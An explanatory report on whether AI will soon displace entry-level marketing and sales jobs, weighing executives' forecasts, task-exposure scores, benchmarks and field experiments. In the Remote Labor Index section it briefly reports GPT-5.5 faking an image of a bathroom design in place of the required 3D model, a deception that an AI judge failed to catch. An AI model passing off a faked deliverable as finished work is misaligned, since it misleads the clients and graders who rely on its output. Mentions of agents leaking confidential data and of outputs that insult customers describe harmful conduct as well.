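# Will AI displace entry-level marketing and sales jobs soon? How to judge the evidence

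## Stating the forecast so that it can be tested

Entry-level marketing and sales jobs are office jobs in which people with little or no experience find possible customers, write to them, advertise to them and arrange for a senior colleague to sell to them. The work is mostly reading, writing, looking things up and moving information between programs. AI systems have taken on a growing share of such tasks since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Vendors now also sell AI agents, which use tools such as email, a browser or a customer database to carry out tasks with many steps.

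Some heads of AI companies have forecast that AI will soon eliminate much junior office work. Other executives and some economists disagree. The two sides often mean different things by "jobs", "soon" and "displace", so the forecast needs precise definitions of these terms before evidence can count for or against it.

### The jobs and their official codes

A sales development representative (SDR), which some firms call a business development representative, finds and contacts possible customers and books meetings for senior sellers. SDRs usually start the week by building a list of prospects. They filter a database of companies by industry, size and software, then pick out the people likely to have a say in buying. They then do account research, reading each company's news and job adverts for a reason to get in touch. They spend most of their remaining hours on cold emails and calls, most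 of which go unanswered. When somebody replies, the SDR qualifies the lead by asking enough about need, budget and timing to judge whether it is worth a senior seller's time, then books a meeting and writes up the notes.

Employers usually pay SDRs a base salary plus a bonus for each meeting that takes place or each lead that the senior seller accepts. A firm therefore already knows roughly what it pays per meeting, which makes the job unusually easy to compare with software. After a year or two, SDRs who do well tend to move up to account executive, the seller who runs the meetings and closes the deals.

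Junior marketers have titles such as marketing coordinator or marketing assistant. They draft emails, social media posts and product pages. They set up campaigns by choosing an audience, loading the text and images, adding tracking links and scheduling the send. They also report clicks and sales to their manager and follow up with designers, agencies and event venues. The job leads to specialist posts, in search advertising for example, and then to managing a channel or a brand. Junior marketers mostly earn a fixed salary and aren't paid by the piece, so their output is harder to count.

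US statistics sort workers by the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), the government's list of occupations. The SOC has no code for SDRs alone, and it doesn't separate junior marketers from experienced ones.

| SOC code (2018 edition) | Official occupation | Junior workers likely to fall under it |
|---|---|---|
| 13-1161 | Market research analysts and marketing specialists | Most junior marketers, together with market research analysts and mid-career specialists |
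| 27-3031 | Public relations specialists | Juniors who write press releases or run social media accounts |
| 41-3091 | Sales representatives of services (except advertising, insurance, financial services and travel) | Many SDRs at software and business-service firms |
| 41-4011, 41-4012 | Sales representatives, wholesale and manufacturing | SDRs at makers and distributors of goods |
| 41-9041 | Telemarketers | SDRs whose employers describe the job as phone work |

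Telemarketing seems to be the closest category in the official figures, but telemarketers solicit orders or donations by phone, and SDRs don't take orders. SDR jobs could therefore shrink considerably without causing a clear drop in any single category.

Researchers often use age as a proxy for seniority. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) treats workers aged 22 to 25 as early-career, using records from ADP, which runs payroll for US employers. Age is a rough proxy because it misses the career changer who becomes a sales development representative at 32 and includes the 25-year-old who is already an account executive.

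### What the forecasters said

The forecast closest to marketing came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in a book interview that drew attention in March 2024. Marketing AI Institute's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Handle “95%” of Marketing Work* recounts that the interviewers asked what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would mean for people who make advertising campaigns. Altman answered that AI would handle "95% of what marketers use agencies, strategists, and creative professionals for today", almost instantly and at almost no cost. He was talking about work that marketers buy in, which leaves out the coordinator who briefs the agency, but the remark sounds like a forecast about jobs when it is shortened to "AI will do 95% of marketing". The forecast also depends on AGI, which Altman described in the same book as AI that can make new scientific breakthroughs on its own, and which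 he expected in "5 years, give or take, maybe slightly longer".

The better-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his warning that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20% "in the next one to five years". The wording is the reporters' paraphrase of an interview. It gives no probability for "could", and it is unclear whether the one to five years apply to the job losses, the unemployment or both. If they apply to both, the last date is May 2030. The article lists technology, finance, law and consulting as the fields at risk. It mentions marketing only as work that AI agents might do and doesn't mention sales development, so anyone who applies the forecast to SDRs is making their own inference.

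Amodei's later versions of the forecast differ in ways that affect how to test it. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs" within one to five years. Amodei had changed "could" to "will", but also "wipe out" to "disrupt", and a disrupted job may still exist. If the five years run from the essay, the deadline has also moved to January 2031. In the same sentence, Amodei put AI "more capable than everyone" only one to two years away, so Amodei evidently expects job losses to lag behind AI's capabilities.

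Amodei's tone softened in May 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported his argument that if AI automates 90% of a job, people spend all their time on the other 10% and get about ten times as much done. He added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy's ability to adjust. A month later he was gloomier again, writing in an essay covered by Business Today (2026) that lasting job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In a policy framework published that same month, Anthropic (2026) accepted that some displacement may be unavoidable, "though we cannot say how much". By 25 November, Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, was reporting the warning as one about "some" entry-level white-collar jobs, which is too vague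 for any employment figure to refute.

Anthropic's economists put numbers on their scenarios for 2030. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), white-collar employment falls by about 4% in a "substantial" scenario and by more than 20% in the most extreme one. These figures cover white-collar workers of all ages, so they aren't directly comparable with "half of entry-level jobs". If entry-level posts made up a fifth of white-collar work, for instance, halving them would lower the total by only 10%.

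Altman retreated more plainly, telling a banking conference on 26 May 2026 that he was "delighted to be wrong", having expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'*, 2026). He explained that people care about dealing with people, and said he had let an AI answer his messages, then gone back to answering some himself. He cited no employment figures, and said the risk might still turn out to be real. In October, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z* (Fore, 2026) still reported him saying that AI will upend jobs.

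In response to the 95% remark, MediaPost's *Marketing's Metamorphosis* argued that agencies could survive by specialising in particular sectors and advertising platforms. Two days after the Axios interview, CNN (2025) pointed out that Amodei also sells the technology, and that a forecast of enormous effects helps advertise it. That is a good reason to discount his confidence, but it doesn't settle whether he is right. An AI company can also have an incentive to reassure people, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Altman gave his reassurance.

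Two later objections address the substance of the forecast more directly. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued in July 2026 that taking over some of a job's tasks is different from eliminating the job. His examples were radiologists and software engineers, whose occupations are growing even as AI does more and more of their tasks. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 adds in *奥特曼承认：高估了AI抢饭碗！黄仁勋：失业论完全搞反了* (2026) that this holds only if firms use the time saved to do more business. Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, wrote the same month that no occupation in the US Labor Department's task database has all its tasks handled by Claude, and that unemployment had not worsened among the workers most exposed to automation relative to others. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, notes that McCrory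 nonetheless saw weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs.

### Four things "displace" can mean

Suppose a software firm with ten SDRs buys an AI agent that writes and sends cold emails. It might lay off four of the SDRs. Layoffs are what most people picture and what makes the news, but the reasons firms give for them are unreliable. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) that AI is becoming the convenient explanation for any cut in staff.

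The firm could also leave vacancies unfilled without dismissing anyone. SDRs are promoted or quit within a year or two, so a manager who stops replacing them can shrink the team by four within months. Graduates who never get an offer lose out, but they don't appear in layoff counts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the weakness in young workers' employment comes mainly from reduced hiring, and little of it from workers quitting or losing their jobs.

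A growing firm can also end up with fewer jobs than it would otherwise have had. For example, a firm with ten SDRs might grow to twelve with the AI agent when it would have grown to fifteen without it. Its headcount rises by two, even though the agent kept it from adding three more jobs.

Finally, all ten may keep their jobs but do different work, with more phone calls and more checking of the agent's drafts. Huang describes this case, and it fits the word "disrupt" in Amodei's January essay. The change can still hurt these workers, and in its framework Anthropic urges governments to watch for falling pay, security and quality of work among people who remain employed.

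The most useful definition of displacement is fewer people employed in a job than there would have been without AI, whether through layoffs or reduced hiring. This covers the four dismissals, the empty desks and the three missing hires, but not jobs whose tasks have merely changed. A forecast of "disruption" that also counts changed tasks may well come true even if no SDR loses a job.

### Why the comparison is with a world without AI

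Employment in sales and marketing changes for many reasons. Software firms that lose customers cut SDRs, with or without language models. Anyone who simply compared headcounts before and after would wrongly attribute those cuts to AI. In a boom, the same comparison would miss the firm that stopped hiring at twelve SDRs because of AI. McCrory made this distinction in his own forecast, saying he did not expect noticeably higher unemployment a year on, "at least not because of AI".

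Nobody can observe the world without AI, so researchers use occupations less exposed to it as a stand-in. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by exposure, a score for how much of the work AI could do or speed up, and split them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the most exposed groups had kept pace, it would be 1.10 times its starting level instead of 0.89 times. The kept-pace gap is therefore 1 − 0.89/1.10, or about 19%, well above the 11% fall in a before-and-after count.

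The stand-in is imperfect because more- and less-exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap without attributing it to AI. The gap also overstates the number of jobs lost if graduates who fail to find SDR work take less-exposed jobs instead, because this raises employment in the comparison group.

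### Three versions that could turn out false

A testable forecast has to name an occupation, an age group, the size of the effect, a date and a data source. Here are three examples.

1. By May 2030, employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 as marketing specialists, public relations specialists, sales representatives and telemarketers (the codes in the table above) will be at least 50% below where it would be had it kept pace, since November 2022, with employment of the same age group in the least exposed occupations. The data source is ADP's payroll records.

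2. By December 2028, the same gap, for the same occupations and age group and from the same records, will be at least 30%.

3. By December 2028, the number of SDRs aged 22 to 25 for every account executive in the US will be at least a third lower than in May 2025. The data source is job titles, either in payroll records or in online professional profiles.

The 50% version applies the strongest form of Amodei's May 2025 forecast to these jobs. Starting the count in November 2022 favors him, because it includes any losses from before he made the forecast. The 30% version tests whether something serious will happen fairly soon. For exposed occupations as a whole, the kept-pace gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, and at that rate it would reach about 30% at the end of 2028. A 30% gap in marketing and sales jobs at that point would mean they were doing about as badly as other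 exposed work.

Both depend on a special breakdown of ADP's data by occupation. ADP's customers don't represent US employers as a whole, and about 30% of the records lack a job title, though the researchers fill in some missing occupations from the same worker's records in other months. The free alternative is the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider such sources too imprecise for groups this small.

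The SDR version counts job titles because SDRs have no occupation code of their own. It compares SDRs with account executives because a slump in software sales affects both, so the ratio should change less in a slump than the raw number of SDRs. The ratio can still mislead if AI changes the number of account executives or if firms rename the SDR job. An SDR who becomes a "growth associate", for example, disappears from the count while still booking meetings. Anyone running this test would have to set the list of titles in advance, then check samples of new job adverts for the same work under other names.

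## Scoring how much of the work AI could do

The kept-pace gap compares more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so it depends on how researchers measure exposure. They usually take the official list of tasks in an occupation, rate how much AI would help with each one, and average the ratings. For US jobs, the list comes from O*NET, the Labor Department's task database.

### Rating the tasks

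Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the ratings that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use. They asked whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. A task counts fully if the LLM can do this alone. It counts half if somebody would first have to build software around the model, for example to connect it to a customer database, because that takes extra investment. All other tasks count zero. The occupation's score, β, is therefore

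β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

where E1 is the share of tasks that count fully and E2 is the share that count half.

The table applies this to an SDR job with ten tasks. All its figures are hypothetical. The last two columns are for Anthropic's measure, which also accounts for working time and actual use.

| SDR task | Weight in β | Share of hours | Use of Claude for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a list of prospects from a database | 0.5 | 10% | Hardly any |
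| Research each company | 0.5 | 15% | Complementary |
| Write cold emails | 1 | 15% | Automating |
| Write follow-up messages | 1 | 10% | Automating |
| Draft call scripts | 1 | 5% | Complementary |
| Make cold calls | 0 | 25% | Hardly any |
| Ask a lead about need and budget | 0 | 5% | Hardly any |
| Book the meeting | 0.5 | 5% | Hardly any |
| Write up notes | 1 | 5% | Automating |
| Brief the senior seller | 0 | 5% | Hardly any |

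Of the ten tasks, four count fully and three count half, so β = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. Eloundou and colleagues also calculate a lower bound that counts tasks needing added software as zero (0.40 here) and an upper bound that counts them fully (0.70). Their occupation scores give double weight to tasks that the database marks as core. If the core tasks here were list-building, research, cold emails, cold calls, questioning leads and booking meetings, the SDR's β would be 0.50. The average occupation scores about 0.30 on the human ratings.

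A task counts as exposed even if AI only halves the time it takes, so a score of 0.55 doesn't mean AI can do 55% of the job. The seven exposed tasks fill 65% of this SDR's hours, so halving the time spent on each would save about a third of the week.

The ratings are fairly rough. Those from human raters and an early version of GPT-4 matched about 66% of the time, and GPT-4's own ratings matched only 76% of the time when its instructions were reworded. Human and GPT-4 ratings are much closer when averaged across whole occupations. The human raters knew AI well because they had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, but they came from a narrow range of occupations. They also mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for instance, covers both an online merchant and a casino cashier. Human and GPT-4 ratings tended to differ for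 meetings and negotiations, where an LLM helps only if several people change their habits, and sales work involves plenty of both.

The ratings also assume an early-2023 LLM, which could accept about 2,000 words of input and had no access to recent facts. Chatbots now search the web, so a rater today might count company research fully, which would raise the SDR's β to 0.60.

### Where marketing and sales jobs rank

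Brynjolfsson and colleagues use GPT-4's ratings to sort occupations into five exposure groups. The most exposed group includes market research analysts and marketing specialists, public relations specialists, telemarketers, and sales representatives who sell non-technical goods for manufacturers and wholesalers. Marketing managers, sales managers, and representatives who sell technical and scientific products are one group lower. Retail salespeople are in the middle group.

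Most junior marketers therefore work in occupations with top exposure scores. SDRs are harder to place. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the fifty largest occupations in each exposure group, and none of the lists includes sales representatives of services, the occupation code for many software SDRs. The ranking can also put SDRs who do the same work in different groups. An SDR who sends cold emails all day for a maker of laboratory instruments could be one group lower than an SDR who does the same for a furniture maker.

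### Counting what people already use AI for

People may not use AI for a task even when it could save them time. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) give the example of authorizing drug refills, which an LLM could speed up but which they never saw Claude doing. They therefore combined the Eloundou ratings with records of Claude use from August and November 2025 into a score they call observed exposure.

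An occupation's score counts only the tasks that an LLM could theoretically speed up and that show enough work-related use of Claude. Automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works alongside Claude gets half. The score is the average across all of the occupation's tasks, weighted by the share of working time each one takes.

In the SDR table, cold emails, follow-ups and notes take up 30% of the hours and count in full, which gives 30 points. Research and call scripts take up another 20% and get half weight, which adds 10 points. Observed exposure is therefore 40%, compared with 50% for β, also weighted by hours.

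Real marketing and sales jobs score higher than this. CBS News' *Anthropic is tracking which jobs are most exposed to AI* gives 65% for market research analysts and marketing specialists and 63% for sales representatives in wholesale and manufacturing. They rank fifth and sixth among roughly 800 occupations, and computer programmers rank first with 75%.

In other fields, use is far behind what is theoretically possible. LLMs could speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematical occupations, but Massenkoff and McCrory found that Claude covered only 33%, a gap of 61 points. Even if an LLM could speed up everything they do, the gap would be at most 35 points for marketing specialists and 37 for the sales representatives. Part of the difference is because the computing figure averages a whole field, including occupations with little AI use. Still, marketing specialists and the sales representatives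 score near the top on both theoretical and observed exposure, so their high ranking doesn't depend on one method.

In the 65% figure, a task counts as covered once Claude use passes a threshold, even if most marketers still do it by hand, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude does 65% of their work. Massenkoff and McCrory had to choose that threshold and how much extra weight to give automated use. They report that the ranking of occupations hardly changes under other choices, which supports marketing's place near the top more than it supports the exact percentage.

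Claude's records also include the task but not the job of the person who asked for it. If a founder has Claude write cold emails, the exposure score for sales representatives rises, even if the firm has none. The records don't cover other companies' AI models either, so they probably miss some tasks that people do with AI.

The scores are also more than a year behind current use. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report, part of a series on how people use Claude, compares observed exposure with what workers say about their own jobs but gives no new scores for marketing or sales occupations (Anthropic, 2026). In mid-November, the index's public dashboard still listed its last update as 26 June.

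### Automating or complementary use

Observed exposure depends on how Anthropic sorts conversations. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the 2025 paper that introduced the sorting, had Claude assign each conversation to one of five patterns, or to none. Two patterns count as automating. In one, the user hands over a task completely, and in the other, a feedback loop, the user reports back what happened, such as an error message. The other three, in which the user asks Claude to explain something, check work or refine a draft with them, count as complementary.

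Feedback loops and joint refinement are hard to tell apart. Anthropic's June report gives an example of a feedback loop, which is automating, in which a user asks the AI to edit an email and then make it more casual. In the original scheme, drafting a marketing strategy and then asking for concrete metrics is joint refinement, which is complementary. A junior marketer might reasonably see these as the same way of working.

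In the first dataset, 57% of conversations were classed as complementing the user's work and 43% as automating it. However, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) notes that users may rewrite Claude's text after copying it out of the chat. An SDR who asks for an email, pastes it into another program and changes half of it would count as having automated the task.

The result also depends heavily on which product people use. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), automation was the main type of use in 97% of tasks done through the API, which lets businesses build Claude into their own software, but in only 47% of tasks on the Claude.ai website. In the June 2026 data, the typical conversation that produced a blog post, a staple of junior marketing, took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat and office products, but a single human prompt in Claude Code,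 Anthropic's programming agent.

Even changes over time can result from how uses are classified. The trade publication PPC Land reports that automating use through the API fell sharply in the index's March 2026 edition because of a change in how workflows were classified. Labeling whole tasks as one type or the other also hides near-even splits. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI automation, labels each task by whichever use is more common, so one task counts as complementary on a split of 48.23% to 47.87%.

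These problems make it hard to say which type of use is more common in marketing and sales. In the March 2025 data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues list marketing managers among the least automated occupations and sales representatives among the most complemented. In pooled data from September 2025 to April 2026, they list sales managers among the most automated and marketing managers among the most complemented. The results for marketing managers look fairly consistent, but the sales results don't show a clear reversal because they cover different occupations. Supervisors of office staff did switch, from the most automated list in the early data to the most complemented list in the later data.

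An occupation can rank high on both lists, because some conversations fit neither type. Unlike the March 2025 data, the later data include API use, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from people working differently.

How a task is labeled can change an exposure score considerably. If Anthropic's system classed the SDR's cold emails and follow-ups as complementary, observed exposure would fall from 40% to 27.5%, even though the SDR's work would be the same.

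### What a high score leaves out

Exposure scores are weak evidence of how well AI does the work. The Eloundou raters judged whether an LLM could match human quality without testing it on each task, and Claude's usage records count an email even if the user threw it away. In its January 2026 index report, Anthropic weighted each task by Claude's success rate and the task's importance to the job, which changed the exposure estimates. Data entry keyers still scored high, but Claude succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer. AI is therefore more likely to automate a short follow-up message than a plan for a whole campaign.

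They also ignore cost, which can keep people doing work that machines could do. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. Generating text is much cheaper than running a robot, so cost should be far less of a barrier to automating cold emails. But a firm that wants an AI agent to do an SDR's job still has to pay for contact data, connecting the agent to its systems and having somebody check the results.

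Someone also has to answer for what the agent sends. If it offers a discount that doesn't exist or writes to people who have opted out, the firm faces the complaints, so a manager may well insist on approving every message. Eloundou and colleagues say the need for such oversight is hard to predict. Massenkoff and McCrory list legal limits and human checking among the reasons people use AI for less than it could do.

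Averaging the ratings also treats tasks as independent, although an SDR's tasks depend on one another. A wrong fact in the company research makes the email wrong too, and a badly qualified lead wastes an hour of the senior seller's time even if the email was good. Eloundou and colleagues concede that their analysis would be largely invalid if jobs don't break down into tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory cite an argument by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that in jobs where every task has to go right, employment may not change until AI has reached all of them. On that view, an SDR who still had to make cold calls could keep the job even if AI wrote every email.

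The scores also cover everyone in an occupation, including people whose work is unlike a junior's. The 65% for marketing applies to both the coordinator who schedules emails and the analyst who designs a pricing survey. Exposure is probably higher than 65% for juniors who mostly write drafts and reports, and lower for those who mostly deal with designers and event venues.

Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users gives some evidence that junior workers are more exposed to AI. Respondents estimated what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and those with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year. These are opinions from regular Claude users in all kinds of jobs, so the difference may not hold in marketing and sales.

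An SDR's observed exposure depends a lot on how they divide their time. If the SDR in the table spent half the week on cold calls instead of a quarter, and cut everything else in proportion, it would fall from 40% to about 27%.

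## Testing AI on real sales and marketing tasks

Exposure scores don't show how well AI does a task, so researchers also give AI systems the work and grade the results. On a benchmark, the AI gets a fixed set of tasks with all the files it needs. A high score shows that it can produce a usable email or price quote once somebody has decided what to ask for. Other researchers buy finished freelance projects, give an AI the same brief and judge whether a paying client would accept its version. Only field experiments can show whether AI's work sells anything, because real customers see the advertisement or take the call. But these experiments take so long to run and publish that the AI in them is often a year or two old.

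### Benchmarks on set tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark for office work, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared an AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

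In one of the sales tasks, the AI acts as an account manager at a medical equipment maker and has to quote a price to a possible customer. It gets the customer's request and a price spreadsheet, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and returns the quote as an Excel file. Brand and Burnham (2026) use this example in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. A junior salesperson might well do this job, though it comes later in a sale than an SDR's work.

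In the original 2025 results, graders rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the expert's, the best score of any model. The strongest models nearly matched the experts in wholesale and retail trade, but did badly in some other sectors. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, winning 60% of comparisons and tying 14%. That score probably understates what current models can do. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but reported no GDPval result for it, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article on the model's test scores.

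The severity of mistakes matters too, because a sales email goes straight to a customer. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate GPT-5's work on the tasks where it had lost to the human. The experts most often called it acceptable but weaker. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that includes insulting a customer. GPT-5 lost roughly 60% of its comparisons, so nearly 2% of all its work would be catastrophic. Newer models may well do better, but a manager would want to know the current figure before letting an agent send thousands of emails unchecked.

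GDPval leaves out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication between people. An SDR's prospect list consists of personal data, the customer database is company software, and calls are communication. The benchmark is therefore useful for judging how well AI can research companies and draft emails, but much less useful for judging the rest of the job.

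*CRMArena-Pro* (2025), from researchers at Salesforce, tests AI agents on customer relationship management (CRM) software, which sales teams use to record contacts and deals. Leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when the user gave them the whole request in one message, but about 35% when they had to get information over several messages. Sales development representatives (SDRs) face a similar task when they qualify leads, since prospects rarely volunteer their budget and timing.

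Having to get information from someone seems to hurt AI agents' performance more than the number of steps in a task does. The best agents completed more than 83% of single-message tasks that involved carrying out a workflow. They also did a poor job of protecting confidential information, and instructions that improved this often made them worse at the task.

Those scores date from May 2025, and AI agents have since become much better at operating office software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises updating customer records in a CRM as one of the routine jobs the model can take over. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that on AutomationBench, a different test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%, up from 31.4% for the previous Fable version. These percentages aren't comparable with CRMArena-Pro's because the tasks differ, but a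 score of about half would be poor for anyone whose job is to keep customer records in order.

Epoch AI has also tried current models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including those two, met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch is a research organisation, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a sales team. But it suggests that a model can score well on benchmarks and still produce work that an employer wouldn't accept from its own staff.

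### Paid projects and the client's standard

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, most of them bought from freelancers who work through the website Upwork. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. The agent gets the brief and the input files, and has to deliver the finished work without asking questions. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's original. The agent passes if a majority think that a reasonable client would accept its work and that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the original. The share of projects an agent passes is its automation rate.

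The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 4% by February 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November. That is a rise from 6 to about 99 out of 240 projects in thirteen months. Brand and Burnham had expected AI to take longer to reach the maximum score on this benchmark than on the other two they reviewed, but the best score then rose tenfold in nine months. However, the latest jump comes from one model. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score about 21%.

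Some of the rise may come from better setups for the AI agents. The first agents usually had an hour per project, and their work cost $2.34 on average. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised drafts until the work improved, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. But better setups can't explain all of the rise. In the July round, Fable 5 passed about twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, which had the same kind of setup but a smaller budget. Claude Opus 4.5 had also scored only about 4% after earlier improvements to the setup.

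The July test capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. The average cost may have been lower, but the cap isn't far below the $200 that a typical freelancer charged. AI that needs a day of computing and several rounds of criticism can cost more than you'd expect from the price of a single chatbot answer.

The projects include hardly any of the work that Upwork classes as marketing. They come from 23 of its 64 categories, none of which is in its "Sales and Marketing" group. Mazeika and colleagues excluded digital marketing, marketing strategy and sales copywriting from the start. They left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, and search engine optimisation because its results take time to appear. They also avoided work that requires talking to the client.

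Some projects resemble what marketing teams order, such as product videos, logos and presentations. One was to make two Halloween-themed Facebook ads for a 20%-off sale, and Manus had already completed it successfully in 2025. Another was to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Fable 5's version was smoother than earlier models' but not good enough for a client to accept. The published breakdown groups projects by type of product, such as video or graphic design, so it doesn't give a share for advertising.

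The index therefore doesn't show that AI can do 41% of a junior marketer's work. It probably understates how well AI writes, because it leaves out writing projects that AI could already do. But it doesn't test whether AI can run a campaign for three months, deal with an event venue or work out what a vague manager wants. It is most useful here as evidence of how fast AI is improving at whole projects.

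Human graders are still necessary for such tests. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design instead of rendering its own 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. A software vendor that grades its sales agent with another AI could similarly overstate the agent's quality.

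### Experiments with real customers

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested AI on a typical junior marketing task, making online advertisements. In October 2024, they randomly assigned 2,234 people from a US survey panel to work with either another person or an AI agent, without telling them which. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many ads as it could for a think tank's annual report. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an ad.

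People with an AI partner made 50% more ads each than people with a human partner. But one person with an AI still made only about three-quarters as many ads as two people together, so the result isn't a case for replacing half of every team. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment can't show how much the AI added to what one person could have done.

Human raters scored the AI teams' text about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale, and their images about 0.1 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and got 7,546 clicks. Neither the click rate nor the cost per click, which averaged $7.53, differed significantly between the groups. Given the margin of error, the AI teams' click rate was unlikely to be more than about 6% worse or 4% better. Getting more ads of equal quality is useful to a marketing manager. But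 the participants weren't professional marketers, and a skilled junior marketer might have beaten both groups.

The results are less favorable to AI when it has to persuade people by phone. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human callers who asked borrowers to make overdue payments. The AI callers were substantially less effective. The evidence comes from a randomized experiment and a comparison of borrowers just on either side of a cut-off (regression discontinuity). Debt collectors don't sell anything, but like SDRs they call people who would rather not talk and try to get a commitment from them.

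Much of the gap closed when human callers took over six days after the missed payment. But a year later, borrowers whose first calls came from AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those who had only dealt with humans, and they were more likely to miss later payments. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by promises they make to an AI. If that is right, prospects who agree to a sales meeting when an AI calls them may also be less likely to turn up.

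*Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, *Marketing Science*, 2019) reports an older experiment in which more than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. When customers weren't told that the caller was a machine, chatbots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. Those customers considered the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its abilities were the same.

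The comparison with inexperienced workers matters most for entry-level jobs, and the bot did better than they did. But the calls were highly structured, which gave a bot that stuck to its script an advantage over a nervous beginner. A borrower who has missed a payment is likely to give an explanation that no script covers, which may be why Choi and colleagues found a worse result for AI even with newer technology.

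The size of the disclosure effect today is unclear. Luo and colleagues found the effect was weaker among customers who had used AI before, and many more people have used AI since 2019. The effect was also weaker when the disclosure came later in the conversation. A firm that uses AI callers would have to test the effect on its own customers.

These experiments are weak evidence of how well the newest models sell. GPT-4o is several generations old, Choi and colleagues' paper dates from March 2025, and the 2019 bots came before ChatGPT. If the advertising experiment were repeated with a newer model, the AI would probably make better images, which were a weakness of the teams working with GPT-4o. It is less clear whether the ads would get more clicks, since a full point of text quality was associated with a click rate only about 3.5% higher.

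### What a booked meeting costs

AI looks extremely cheap if the calculation stops at its price. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did the average GDPval task for about 1/474 of what an expert would cost. They then added the cost of checking its work and redoing what failed:

expected cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

GPT-5's fee was under $1 per task, an expert's review cost $86, and an expert working without AI cost $361. The model's work was good enough on 39% of tasks. If an expert reviews every task and redoes the rest, the average cost is about $307 per task. The expert working alone costs 474 times as much as the model's fee, but only 1.18 times as much as this total. If 74% of the model's work were good enough, the average would fall to about $180, half the cost of the expert alone. Even with a perfect model, having an expert check everything would cost $86 per task.

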